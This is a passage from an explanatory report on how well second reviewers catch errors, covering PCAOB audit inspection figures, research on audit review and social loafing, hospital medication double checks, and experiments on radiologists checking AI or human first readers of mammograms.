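PCAOB staff reported in 2023 that 37% of the firms they inspected in 2020 had a deficiency in their engagement quality reviews, as did 42% of those inspected in 2022. The table gives the underlying counts.

| Type of audit firm | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms in global networks | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 2 of 27 | 1 of 36 | 10 of 51 |
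| Other US firms, more than 100 public clients | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 8 |
| Other US firms, 100 or fewer public clients | 27 of 103 | 35 of 81 | 34 of 80 |
| Other foreign firms | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Auditors of brokers and dealers | 42 of 65 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| All | 81 of 218 | 71 of 191 | 86 of 207 |

The last category covers audits of firms that trade securities. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected from this category in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Without this category, the share of audit firms with deficient reviews rose more steeply, from about 25% in 2020 to 39% in 2022.

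It is hard to say how much of that rise was real. The PCAOB highlighted a 33-percentage-point jump among the US firms in global networks, but this amounts to two firms. The PCAOB inspects most of the smaller firms only once every three years, so each year's figures cover a different set of them. The table does show that these problems were common and most of the mid-sized US firms had them every year.

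Inspectors record a deficiency here when they consider the failures in a firm's reviews pervasive enough to criticize its quality control. So the 42% is a share of firms, and the share of reviews that failed could be much higher or lower.

Inspectors use a "comment form" to notify a firm of a problem. Of the forms about engagement quality reviews in 2021 and 2022, 82% concerned faults in the audit that the reviewing partner had missed. Most of the rest concerned the review process. For instance, about 5% of the forms involved firms that had not carried out a required review.

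Inspectors infer these failures from faults that remain in the audit after the partner's review. This is often fair, but an inspector can spend time on a few areas chosen for their difficulty, while the reviewing partner has to cover all of the audit's main judgments before the company's reporting deadline. The radiologists who looked back at mammograms taken before an interval cancer had a similar advantage.

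Inspectors were still criticising firms' engagement quality reviews in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). That year the board also assessed whether firms had fixed the quality-control problems described in 101 earlier inspection reports. In about a third of cases, firms had not fixed all of them. The update lists engagement quality review first among the areas where firms most often fell short. It gives no newer figure to compare with the 42%.

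The PCAOB publishes more recent figures for audits as a whole. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. Unless the firm skipped the review, a reviewing partner had approved each of these audits. The share fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits in 2025.

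The 2025 average covers firms with very different rates. At the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the rate fell from 20% to 8%. The two next-largest US firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The rate among foreign firms outside the global networks was 58%.

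George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains the whole improvement. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's earlier progress would have lowered their rate to between 14% and 17%. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years.

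Kramer suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. He concedes that this is speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. Audits themselves may also have improved. The PCAOB credited part of the 2024 improvement to closer supervision and review, better training, and more time working together in person. But if inspectors changed their standards between 2024 and 2025, the two years' rates can't be compared, and readers couldn't detect the change from the figures alone.

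### The errors that leave no trace

Even if inspectors were perfectly consistent, the deficiency rate would be a poor measure of how well reviewing partners catch errors, because it also depends on how often the audit teams make serious mistakes. For example, two firms might each carry out 100 audits. At the first, the teams make serious mistakes in 80 audits and the reviewing partners catch 60 of those audits. At the second, the teams make serious mistakes in 25 and the reviewing partners catch 5. Both firms have 20 deficient audits, but the reviewing partners catch 75% of the bad audits at the first firm and only 20% at the second.

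The PCAOB's figures include the errors that reviewing partners missed but not the ones they caught. When a reviewing partner sends work back and the team fixes it, the audit counts in the statistics like any audit that was sound from the start. Breast screening programmes avoid this problem because they count the cancers found at screening as well as the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

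The Journal of Accountancy gives two examples of reviewing partners catching errors. In one, a retailer had bought a smaller chain during the year. The audit team attributed the whole change in stock, customer debts and unpaid bills to ordinary trading, when some of it came from the purchase. The reviewing partner noticed, and the team corrected the cash flow statement just before the deadline.

The reviewing partner caught the other error too late to fix it fully. A manufacturer was having its first full audit after years of more limited checks, and the audit team had not tested the value of its inventory at the start of the year. By the time the partner pointed this out, nobody could go back and count it. The firm could give an opinion on the year-end balance sheet, but not on the year's profit or cash flows. The review stopped the firm from issuing an unsupported opinion, but the client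 did not get the full audit it had paid for.

These examples show that reviewing partners catch some serious problems. To find out how often, a firm would have to record every significant fault that its reviewing partners send back, then have someone else re-examine the same audits for faults the partners missed. The firm could not simply combine its own log with the PCAOB's published rate, because PCAOB inspectors look at a different and much smaller set of audits.

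The inspected audits aren't typical either. The PCAOB chooses audits largely by risk and picks some at random. In 2024 its priorities included regional banks and companies that had been through mergers. The deficiency rate across all audits is therefore probably lower than the published rate. But inspectors look at only parts of each audit and must miss some faults.

A company's accounts can also be right even when the audit was deficient. In the coat example, the team might have accepted the managers' sales forecast without testing it, and the forecast might still turn out to be right. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), an industry body, makes this point in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). Of 312 audits inspected in 2025, only one led the company to restate its accounts. If these were the audits by the six largest US audit firms, as seems likely, about 40 had a deficiency.

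This is a useful correction, but the other 39 or so are still not harmless. Investors pay for an audit because they can't tell good accounts from bad ones, and an auditor who is right by luck gives them no protection the next time. The correction does mean that the inspection figures measure how well auditors support their opinions, and are a poor guide to how many false figures get past two partners.

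### What reviewers notice that preparers overlook

In an experiment published in 1993, Robert Libby and Ken Trotman tested what auditors remembered of a set of evidence after either making a judgment from it or reviewing such a judgment. Those who had made the judgment recalled relatively more of the evidence that agreed with it, while the reviewers recalled relatively more of the evidence against it.

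So the auditor who decided that the coats were worth $10 million would tend to remember the strong sales, while a reviewer would tend to remember the cancelled order. This is more encouraging than the evidence from radiology and pathology, where seeing a colleague's answer tended to pull the second reader towards it. The difference may be that a second radiologist has to answer the same question as the first, whereas an audit reviewer has to find what is wrong with an existing answer.

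This finding has two limits. Reviewers may remember contrary evidence without acting on it. The reviewers in this experiment also had that evidence in front of them, whereas a reviewing partner may not.

Reviewers of different ranks also tend to catch different kinds of errors. Robert Ramsay reported in 1994 that when audit managers and seniors (the rank below) reviewed workpapers containing errors, the managers were relatively better at finding conceptual errors and the seniors at finding mechanical ones. In the coat memo, relying on last year's prices when fashion has changed would be a conceptual error, and adding up the coats wrongly would be a mechanical one.

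The two ranks therefore complement each other, as the claims handler and the lawyer did in the insurance example, but only if somebody does each kind of check. If the manager assumes that the senior has checked the arithmetic and the senior hasn't, the reviewing partner is unlikely to notice, since she doesn't examine workpapers in detail. She is better placed to question whether last year's prices were the right ones to use.

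### How the preparer's view gets into the file

Jay Rich, Ira Solomon and Ken Trotman argued in 1997 that audit review should be understood as a form of persuasion, because a junior auditor knows that his manager will read his memo and judge him by it. He wants the manager to accept his work with as few questions as possible, so he chooses what to include and how to word it to that end, and may adapt it to what he knows of the manager's preferences. The manager knows this and has to decide how far to trust him.

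Even an auditor who honestly believes the coats will sell may write three paragraphs about demand and half a sentence about the cancelled order, because the order seems unimportant to him. If the firm deleted his conclusion from the memo, a reader would still think the coats will sell. Mammography software can hide the first reader's answer from the second and leave the image untouched. This is harder in an audit because the first auditor's judgment can also affect which evidence goes into the file, and the firm can't hide that influence without hiding the evidence too.

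In experiments published in 1999, David Ricchiute tested both halves of this process on judgments about whether a company could stay in business. Audit seniors tended to document evidence that fitted the decision they had reached, and that evidence then influenced partners' decisions. This is compatible with Libby and Trotman's result, because reviewers may be good at spotting contrary evidence when the file contains it and still go wrong when the preparer has left it out.

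Michele Frank and Vicky Hoffman studied what happens when reviewers try to allow for a preparer's bias. As Compliance Week reported, they gave nearly 120 managers and senior managers from the Big Four a hypothetical audit online, in which the preparer's feelings about the client's staff could have coloured his judgment. They asked the managers whether they agreed with the audit team's decision on a $1.2 million write-down of stock. In some cases, the managers gave the team the benefit of the doubt even when they were trying not to.

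Frank and Hoffman call this an "ironic rebound effect". Psychologists have found that people who try not to think about something often think about it more, and a reviewer who tries to ignore a preparer's opinion may have the same difficulty. A single hypothetical case can't show how often this happens in real audits, but the result is a reason to doubt that warning reviewers about bias is enough. It resembles the result with dermatopathologists, who were swayed by a colleague's diagnosis even when they said they were not influenced.

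A more promising approach is to ask for something the memo doesn't contain. The reviewing partner could request a list of all cancelled orders, or ask the junior auditor for the strongest evidence against his conclusion. A preparer who left something out without thinking about it may well remember it when asked. Talking with the team is therefore the partner's best chance of learning what the file lacks, though the people answering her questions also wrote the file.

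### Reviewing a fellow partner

The engagement partner and the reviewing partner usually belong to the same firm. They may work in the same office, and one may need the other's approval again next year. This probably affects some reviews, but experimental results differ on how much.

In *Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?*, Jones, Strand Norman and Rose (2011) asked reviewers to assess an engagement partner's decision about a contingent liability, a cost that a company may or may not have to pay, such as damages in a pending lawsuit. Depending on how likely the loss is, the company may have to disclose it in a note to the accounts or recognise it (deduct it from profit straight away). The client in the experiment opposed disclosure. Some reviewers came from the engagement partner's own office and others from the firm's national office.

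Reviewers from the national office and from the engagement partner's own office both challenged the partner and recommended disclosure. When the loss was unlikely, the national office reviewers were less inclined to require disclosure than those from the partner's office, the opposite of what one would expect if ties to the partner made reviewers lenient. Jones and colleagues concluded that these reviews can reduce an engagement partner's bias towards the client.

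However, both groups accepted the engagement partner's decision on whether the company should recognise the liability. A note to the accounts usually hurts a client less than a reduction in profit, so the reviewers may have resisted where it was easier to do so. Alternatively, the engagement partner may have been right. Agreement among reviewers with and without ties doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because all partners have an interest in keeping clients, wherever their office is.

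Two later experiments with experienced partners from two Big Four firms in Taiwan had less reassuring results. The first looked at engagement partners who had also been the "contact partner", the person who brought the client to the firm. To recreate some of that involvement, the researchers asked them how much time and effort they would put into winning such a client. These partners then judged how much value one of the client's assets had lost, and their judgments favoured the client more than those of partners who had not played this role.

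In the second experiment, other partners reviewed the engagement partner's judgment. Some learned that the engagement partner had brought in the client, but this made no detectable difference to the loss they thought the client should record. The researchers suggest that reviewing partners may be motivated to favour the engagement partner. If so, knowing about a colleague's conflict of interest is not enough to make a reviewer correct for it. A firm would do better to keep the partner who wins a client from leading that client's audit.

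Partners themselves describe the process as professional and collegial. In a questionnaire, 127 partners with experience of these reviews each recalled a case in which they had discussed a problem directly with the engagement partner. They said the process was mostly about solving difficult accounting questions. Sometimes the reviewing partner's view prevailed and sometimes the engagement partner's, but frequently the two arrived at a new solution.

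These answers show some of the corrections that inspection figures leave out. They don't show how common such corrections are, because the questionnaire covered only reviews in which there was something to resolve, and each partner chose which case to describe. People also tend to remember the disputes they handled well.

An engagement partner is more likely to mention a doubt to a reviewing partner he trusts, but a collegial relationship could also make the reviewing partner reluctant to hold up a colleague's report the day before it is due. Involving the reviewing partner earlier would make an objection less disruptive, and the Journal of Accountancy recommends this for complex audits, but she may then review decisions she helped to make. The PCAOB's 2023 report describes a case from the previous December in which a reviewing partner had carried out audit procedures and prepared workpapers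 himself, and so was no longer an objective judge of the team's work.

### What penalties do to the first partner's effort

The reviewing partner can also affect an audit before reading it, because the engagement partner knows the review is coming. *Second-Partner Review* (Tucker and Matsumura, 1997) studied this effect in the laboratory, using the methods of experimental economics. A simple calculation shows why the effect depends so much on penalties.

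Suppose an engagement partner loses $100,000 in pay if an error he overlooked becomes public, which happens to 1 in 10 such errors. Overlooking an error then costs him $10,000 on average. If a reviewing partner catches half of the errors he overlooks, and he isn't penalized when she corrects him, the average cost falls to $5,000 and he has half as much reason to be careful. If each correction costs him $10,000, perhaps through a lower bonus, the average returns to $10,000. With any larger penalty, he has more reason to be careful than he would without a reviewing partner.

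In this example the break-even penalty is $10,000 however good the reviewing partner is, because it depends only on what an overlooked error would have cost the engagement partner anyway. Since most faulty audits never come to light, that cost may be small, and even modest embarrassment in front of a colleague might make him work harder. The calculation assumes that he weighs costs this way and doesn't respond to the penalty by hiding his doubts from the reviewing partner. Heavy penalties for being corrected would make hiding them more tempting.

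According to the PCAOB, some firms reward or penalise reviewing partners depending on whether inspections find deficiencies in the audits they approved. This gives the partners a reason to review more carefully, but most audits aren't inspected in any given year, and when an inspection finds nothing wrong, the reviewing partner gets no credit for a serious error they caught beforehand. Firms could reward those catches as well if they kept a record of them.

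Incentives don't help a reviewing partner who doesn't have enough time. In another case from June 2023, the PCAOB found that a firm had no adequate system for keeping its partners' workloads low enough for them to review each other's audits competently. Some firms now track partners' workloads before assigning a reviewer, or give reviewing partners assistants.

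## Do checkers try less hard when someone else also checks?

The engagement partner in the last example had a financial reason to be less careful when a colleague would review his work, but people can also slacken when no money is at stake. In well-known experiments on social loafing, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone (described in Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). Experiments on checking, which is a different kind of task, have had mixed results.

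### How low effort differs from anchoring

Checkers can loaf, or try less hard, just because they know a colleague is also checking, but they can be anchored only if they see the colleague's answer. Someone who loafs should spend less time looking, make fewer checks and find fewer errors, even if the colleague's answer is hidden. They should also raise fewer false alarms, because they examine fewer things that could look wrong. An anchored person may look for just as long and make just as many checks, but their answers move towards the colleague's, so they miss more of the errors the colleague missed and agree with more of the colleague's objections, whether right or wrong.

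The two can also combine. For example, the insurer's team leader might skim a letter because she can see that the handler approved it. In that case, hiding his decision should restore her effort.

Screening and pathology records usually show what readers decided but not how hard they looked. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin recorded both in a series of experiments.

### Two people watching the same process

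Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people do three jobs at once in a simulated chemical plant: order chemicals, change coolant, and watch an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to open two of the underlying readings. If they opened nothing within five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen.

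Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others believed that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same chambers, and that the experimenters would judge only the pair's combined result. A partition hid the partner's screen, so neither could see what the other had checked.

Over 48 minutes the system made 144 diagnoses. On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of them (78%), and people with a partner fully checked 85 (59%). People with a partner had no answer to copy, so the difference came from reduced effort rather than anchoring. During the session, people working alone gradually checked more and people with a partner gradually checked less, yet both groups reported about the same motivation.

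On average, the two members of a pair together checked 125 different diagnoses, 13 more than a person working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few pairs the experiment could easily have missed a real gain. If both members had kept checking 78% of the diagnoses, independently of each other, they would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed about half of the possible benefit. The experiment could not measure how many errors loafing would have let through, because the automatic system never made one.

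In Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people looked for failures either alone or with a partner. Paired participants who expected the experimenters to judge only the pair found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Paired participants who expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

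Two checkers can still be better than one even if each finds 25% fewer errors. In the insurance example, two independent readers whose catch rates fell from 80% to 60% would together catch 84% of errors. The second reader would add nothing only if a lone reader caught about 89% of errors, or if the two missed many of the same ones. Loafing is most likely to make a second checker useless where one careful person would catch nearly everything.

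### One person checking after another

In 2022 Cymek and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments in which people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other, again while doing other tasks. In the blinded experiment, the second checker couldn't see the first one's evaluations. Neither checker put in less effort than someone working alone.

In the unblinded experiment, the second checker saw the evaluations of a partner who was almost always right. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a later study of people who check after a robot, reports that second checkers checked less and less over time and, compared with people working alone, missed more of the defects that their partner had overlooked. They didn't put the saved effort into the task that only they did. First checkers didn't reduce their effort. Even these unblinded pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person.

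Cymek's 2024 study tested whether the same thing happens when people have nothing else to do. The participants, 60 in one experiment and 57 in another, searched grainy, mammogram-like images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. Each image was blurred until the participant moved a small sharpening window over it, so the software could record how much of the image they examined and for how long. The 320 images contained only 36 Es. A coloured frame signalled participants to hurry if they spent more than about six seconds per image.

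The participants did not actually work in pairs. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek later combined the results of people who believed they were first checkers with those of people who believed they were second checkers. In the unblinded experiment, second checkers saw a correct mark around every E in the first three-quarters of the images and no marks in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had suddenly become tired. They could find something new only in that last quarter, so the second row of the table covers only those images.

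| Share of Es found | Working alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Unblinded, last quarter | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

The differences between individuals could be due to chance, but pairs clearly did better than one person in both experiments. In the blinded experiment, first and second checkers searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about as much of each image. Two people who each found 40% independently would find about 64% together, so loafing did not reduce how much these pairs found.

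In the unblinded experiment, second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second checkers was statistically significant. Second checkers also raised the fewer false alarms, an average of 0.4 over the whole experiment, compared with 3.8 for first checkers and 1.6 for people working alone. This is consistent with reduced effort, but second checkers may also have seen their job as confirming the existing marks and added one only when they were certain.

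Second checkers may have known that they were doing less. They gave an average answer of 5.2 out of 7 when asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, while first checkers averaged 6.1. The difference just missed statistical significance.

When a partner would see their marks, first checkers searched slightly longer than people working alone, though this too could be chance. English radiologists may do something similar, since first readers recalled more women when the second reader could see their decision.

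People did not search harder alone than as first checkers in any of these sequential experiments. Cymek describes an earlier experiment with ultrasound images of a copper part, in which inspectors found about as many flaws when they expected a second inspection as when they worked alone. These results make it less likely that radiologists read more carefully when nobody else is going to look, and so less likely that studies of breast screening exaggerate what the second reader adds. But volunteers who know that researchers are watching them may try harder than staff on an ordinary working day.

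### When does a second checker slacken?

The first checker's reliability seems to affect how hard the second one tries. In 1997 Jeffrey Conte and Rick Jacobs reported that people checking a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when a less reliable person had. In another of the copper experiments, some second inspectors were told that their colleague was highly experienced, but they could see that this colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. These second inspectors found as many flaws as those who knew nothing about the colleague.

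So a checker's effort may depend more on a colleague's visible record than on the colleague's reputation. The insurer's team leader is most likely to try less hard if the handler is nearly always right. She then has few errors to find but is more likely to miss them.

The experiments differed in too many ways to show why people loafed when they worked in parallel but not when they worked in a blinded sequence. Competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the blinded checkers in 2022 had them too. One possibility is that someone monitoring in parallel can leave each item to the partner, and the item soon disappears, whereas someone working in sequence has a whole batch to get through. Another is that the partner's help seemed more necessary in some tasks than in others. One diligent person could have verified every diagnosis in the chemical plant, but people searching for letters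 found fewer than half of them. Earlier research found that people loaf more on simple tasks, where their contribution duplicates someone else's.

*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from outside health care, and none found that two people detected errors better than one. Two of the studies were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search.

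This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A study that finds no significant difference may be too small, as the 2016 experiment probably was. Cymek and colleagues also point out that two earlier monitoring experiments showed that each partner did less, but never compared the pair's combined result with one person's, so they don't show that the pair achieved no more. In both of Cymek's 2024 experiments, which came after the review, pairs found far more than one person did.

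Two checkers can be no better than one, but the best evidence for this comes from people who monitored a reliable system at the same time, had other work to do and didn't expect to be assessed individually. This evidence doesn't show that second checkers are useless in general.

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records.

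The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but only 36 (1.0%) got one. For 3,296 (92.5%), the first nurse "primed" the second by sharing information that might influence her, for example by telling her the dose instead of letting her work it out. The other 231 doses had an incomplete check or none.

Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* reports that, among doses for which the hospital required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that got one and 71 per 100 that got only a single check. Most errors were minor, but 11% to 13% were potentially moderate to serious. After adjusting for other differences, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Few doses went without a full double check, and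 nurses may have had reasons for skipping it on those.

The results were better when nurses could choose whether to have a second check. They asked for one on 416 of the 1,577 doses that didn't require it, mostly lower-risk medicines such as oral antibiotics and laxatives. PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…* gives error rates of 29 per 100 for these doses and 37 per 100 for the rest. If nurses asked for help with the doses they were unsure about, those doses should have been more prone to error, which makes the lower rate more impressive. But the rate could also be lower because more careful nurses ask for more checks.

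The observers recorded whether each check was independent but not how hard the second nurse concentrated, so their data can't show whether second nurses tried less hard. Priming could have anchored them, made them less careful, or both. The 36 independent checks are also too few to show whether independence would have prevented errors.

Staff sometimes skip most of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. At the children's hospital, double checks took 6.4 minutes each on average and used more than 133 hours of second nurses' time a day.

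Systematic reviews haven't settled whether double-checking drugs works. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one reported only whether nurses did the checks.

The study with no significant difference was a randomised simulation that Douglass and colleagues published in 2018, but its results look more favourable than that suggests. When hospital policy required a double check, 33% of nurses noticed a wrong dose and all noticed a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% when it didn't. However, only 43 pairs of nurses took part, and the two groups handled different drugs, which may have affected how careful they were.

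The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation, accepts that good studies are scarce. It argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but judiciously. This is reasonable, since a study in which 1% of the required checks were independent provides little evidence of how well independent checks work.

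### Checking separately or together

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for simulated trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse and combine it. In the insurer's letters, comparing a policy number with the one on file is matching, while deciding whether an exclusion applies takes analysis. Everyone had a partner, so the simulation shows which kind of double check worked better, but not whether either was better than one person checking alone. It also doesn't show whether the collaborating partners talked each other into mistakes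 or left the work to each other.

Researchers who combine the results of many medical trials face a similar choice when they copy figures from each published trial into a table. Two people often do this job, which is called data extraction. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract figures on harmful side effects. Before the participants cross-checked their work, the error rate per trial was 65% for drug trials and 60% for trials of other treatments. Afterwards, the rates were 45% and 40%.

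These high final error rates could have arisen without anyone trying less hard. Even if two people made errors independently and settled every disagreement correctly, both would have made an error in about 42% of the drug trials and 36% of the others. When each person is wrong more often than right, adding a second person of the same standard can't bring the error rate very low. The experiment randomly assigned the type of trial people worked on, not whether they cross-checked, so the evidence that cross-checking helped comes from a before-and-after comparison.

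An older study by Buscemi and colleagues compared having two people extract data independently with having one person extract it and another verify it. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that independent extraction produced significantly fewer errors (a difference of 21.7%) but took 49 minutes longer on average. The overall conclusions about the treatments barely changed, so verification may be good enough when small errors tend to average out. This applies less to an insurer, because an error in one claimant's letter isn't cancelled out by an error in another's.

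### What keeps checkers careful?

Individual feedback has the most direct support. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier version of the chemical plant experiment, with 46 participants. Those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures, but the effect was smaller if they expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and report it to them. The 2018 experiment showed that this expectation could also restore the advantage of having two people.

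Both experiments tested the promise of feedback in a single session, so they don't show whether the effect would last for months, when staff might learn that the feedback is rare or has no consequences. To give useful feedback, an employer also needs to know which answers were right. Planting errors would provide some cases where the right answer is known. Airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images of bags, mainly because people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. Cymek suggests using fake targets in double checks too, but her experiments didn't test this.

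The evidence for blinding is less direct. The 2022 and 2024 studies each tested blinded and unblinded checking in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have affected the results. Blinding seems most useful for maintaining the second checker's effort when the first checker is very reliable and the second has other tasks to attend to. When people had only one task, blinded and unblinded pairs found about the same share of the targets.

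Making a named person responsible might plausibly help, but it is less well tested. In research on social loafing, people slacken less when others can identify and evaluate their contribution, and Cymek recommends emphasising each checker's accountability for the result. But the Berlin experiments didn't compare pairs that had a named responsible person with pairs that didn't. Putting the team leader's name on a letter may also achieve little if nobody looks at how many errors she catches.

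Hospitals have tried reminders, training with feedback, and barcode systems that record each check. Only four of the 14 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed examined remedies like these. In those four studies, more nurses carried out the required checks, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. More checks don't necessarily reduce errors, since nurses at the children's hospital carried out nearly all the required checks with no clear benefit. Zhao and colleagues also recommend better staffing, redesigned workspaces, and double checks only where the risk is higher, to address problems that nurses report, such as interruptions and having no colleague available.

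Adding a third person is also only a recommendation. Tang and colleagues suggest it for data extraction and Cymek for visual inspection, although she warns that people may loaf more in a larger team. Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities, calculated in 2004 that if each additional person made everyone about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse.

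## Do people check a machine's answer differently from a colleague's?

Most of the second checkers described so far came after a human first checker, or thought they did. Experiments have found that checkers sometimes trust a machine's first answer too much, perhaps because machines don't get tired, and sometimes too little, perhaps because they expect it to make mistakes no colleague would make.

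### The same boxes, from an AI or a radiologist

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI first readers directly in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women who had 95 cancers in total. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists in Strasbourg then read all 220 cases as second readers.

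For each case, the second reader saw marks from either the AI or one of the five radiologists, chosen at random. Whether she was told the source was also random. All the marks appeared as plain boxes. She could accept a box, dismiss it or add her own, and her decision was final because there was no arbitrator. The table shows the results per breast.

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist, then second reader | AI alone | AI, then second reader |
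|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 85.0% | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity | 84.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 83.6% | 71.5% | 79.5% |

The AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists because the researchers had set its threshold to match theirs. At that setting, it flagged many more healthy breasts than they did. Second readers removed enough of these false alarms to improve on the AI by nearly seven percentage points, but still did worse than the pairs of radiologists. The size of the improvement is approximate because first readers were right about 75% of the time in a separate count of all 1,760 double readings, while the rates in the table imply about 79%.

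Sossavi and colleagues also found that, when the first reader had been equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI as after a radiologist. This is compatible with the lower final accuracy after the AI. Suppose the AI gets 26 of 100 breasts wrong and a colleague gets 15 wrong. If the second reader corrects half of the AI's errors and a third of the colleague's, her odds of correcting an error are twice as high for the AI (1 to 1, compared with 1 to 2), but 13 of the AI's errors remain and only 10 of the colleague's.

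The AI's errors may have been easier to spot than a human reader's, so the comparison doesn't establish that radiologists are more suspicious of machines. It accounted for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny ones, and only 21% of those about benign masses. Some of the AI's boxes surrounded tissue in which two experts could see nothing unusual.

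Second readers were worse at catching the first reader's misses than at removing its false alarms. Across all the double readings, they caught 20 of 52 missed cancers, removed 193 of 394 false alarms and added 55 new false alarms. The published rates imply that both readers missed about 14 cancers when the AI read first and about 18 when a radiologist did. So there is no sign that second readers trusted an unmarked image more when the AI had read it first.

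Second readers dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks, or about one in 12, but none of a radiologist's. If they had accepted those 13, sensitivity after the AI would have been about 92%, slightly higher than after a radiologist. In 6 of the 13 cases, the second reader didn't know who had drawn the box, so distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that some boxes were too large or too small to draw attention to the cancer, or that the AI's many false alarms had worn readers down.

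### Does it help to know that the answer came from an AI?

The Strasbourg second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew what kind of first reader they were following, and in 13.6% when they didn't know. These appear to be shares of all cases (84 and 60 out of 440), not of the first readers' errors. The second readers corrected nearly half of those errors.

Sossavi and colleagues take the increase as evidence that people scrutinise an answer more closely when they know it came from an AI. However, their results section describes the figures as the effect of knowing whether the first reader was an AI or a human. Knowing that a mark came from a fellow radiologist may also have helped, for instance because the second reader could infer that it was less likely to be a trivial false alarm.

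Nearly two in five of the women had cancer, and the second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in a normal screening population, the same readers would have recalled 20.8% of women after the AI and 16.8% after a radiologist, whereas English centres recall about 4%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the difference between the two kinds of first reader than of how either would perform in practice. One of the paper's authors works for Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI, although the lower accuracy after the AI does not favour the company's product.

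### What happens when the AI is wrong?

An earlier experiment found radiologists far more trusting. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

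Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gaps between correct and wrong suggestions combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was not real.

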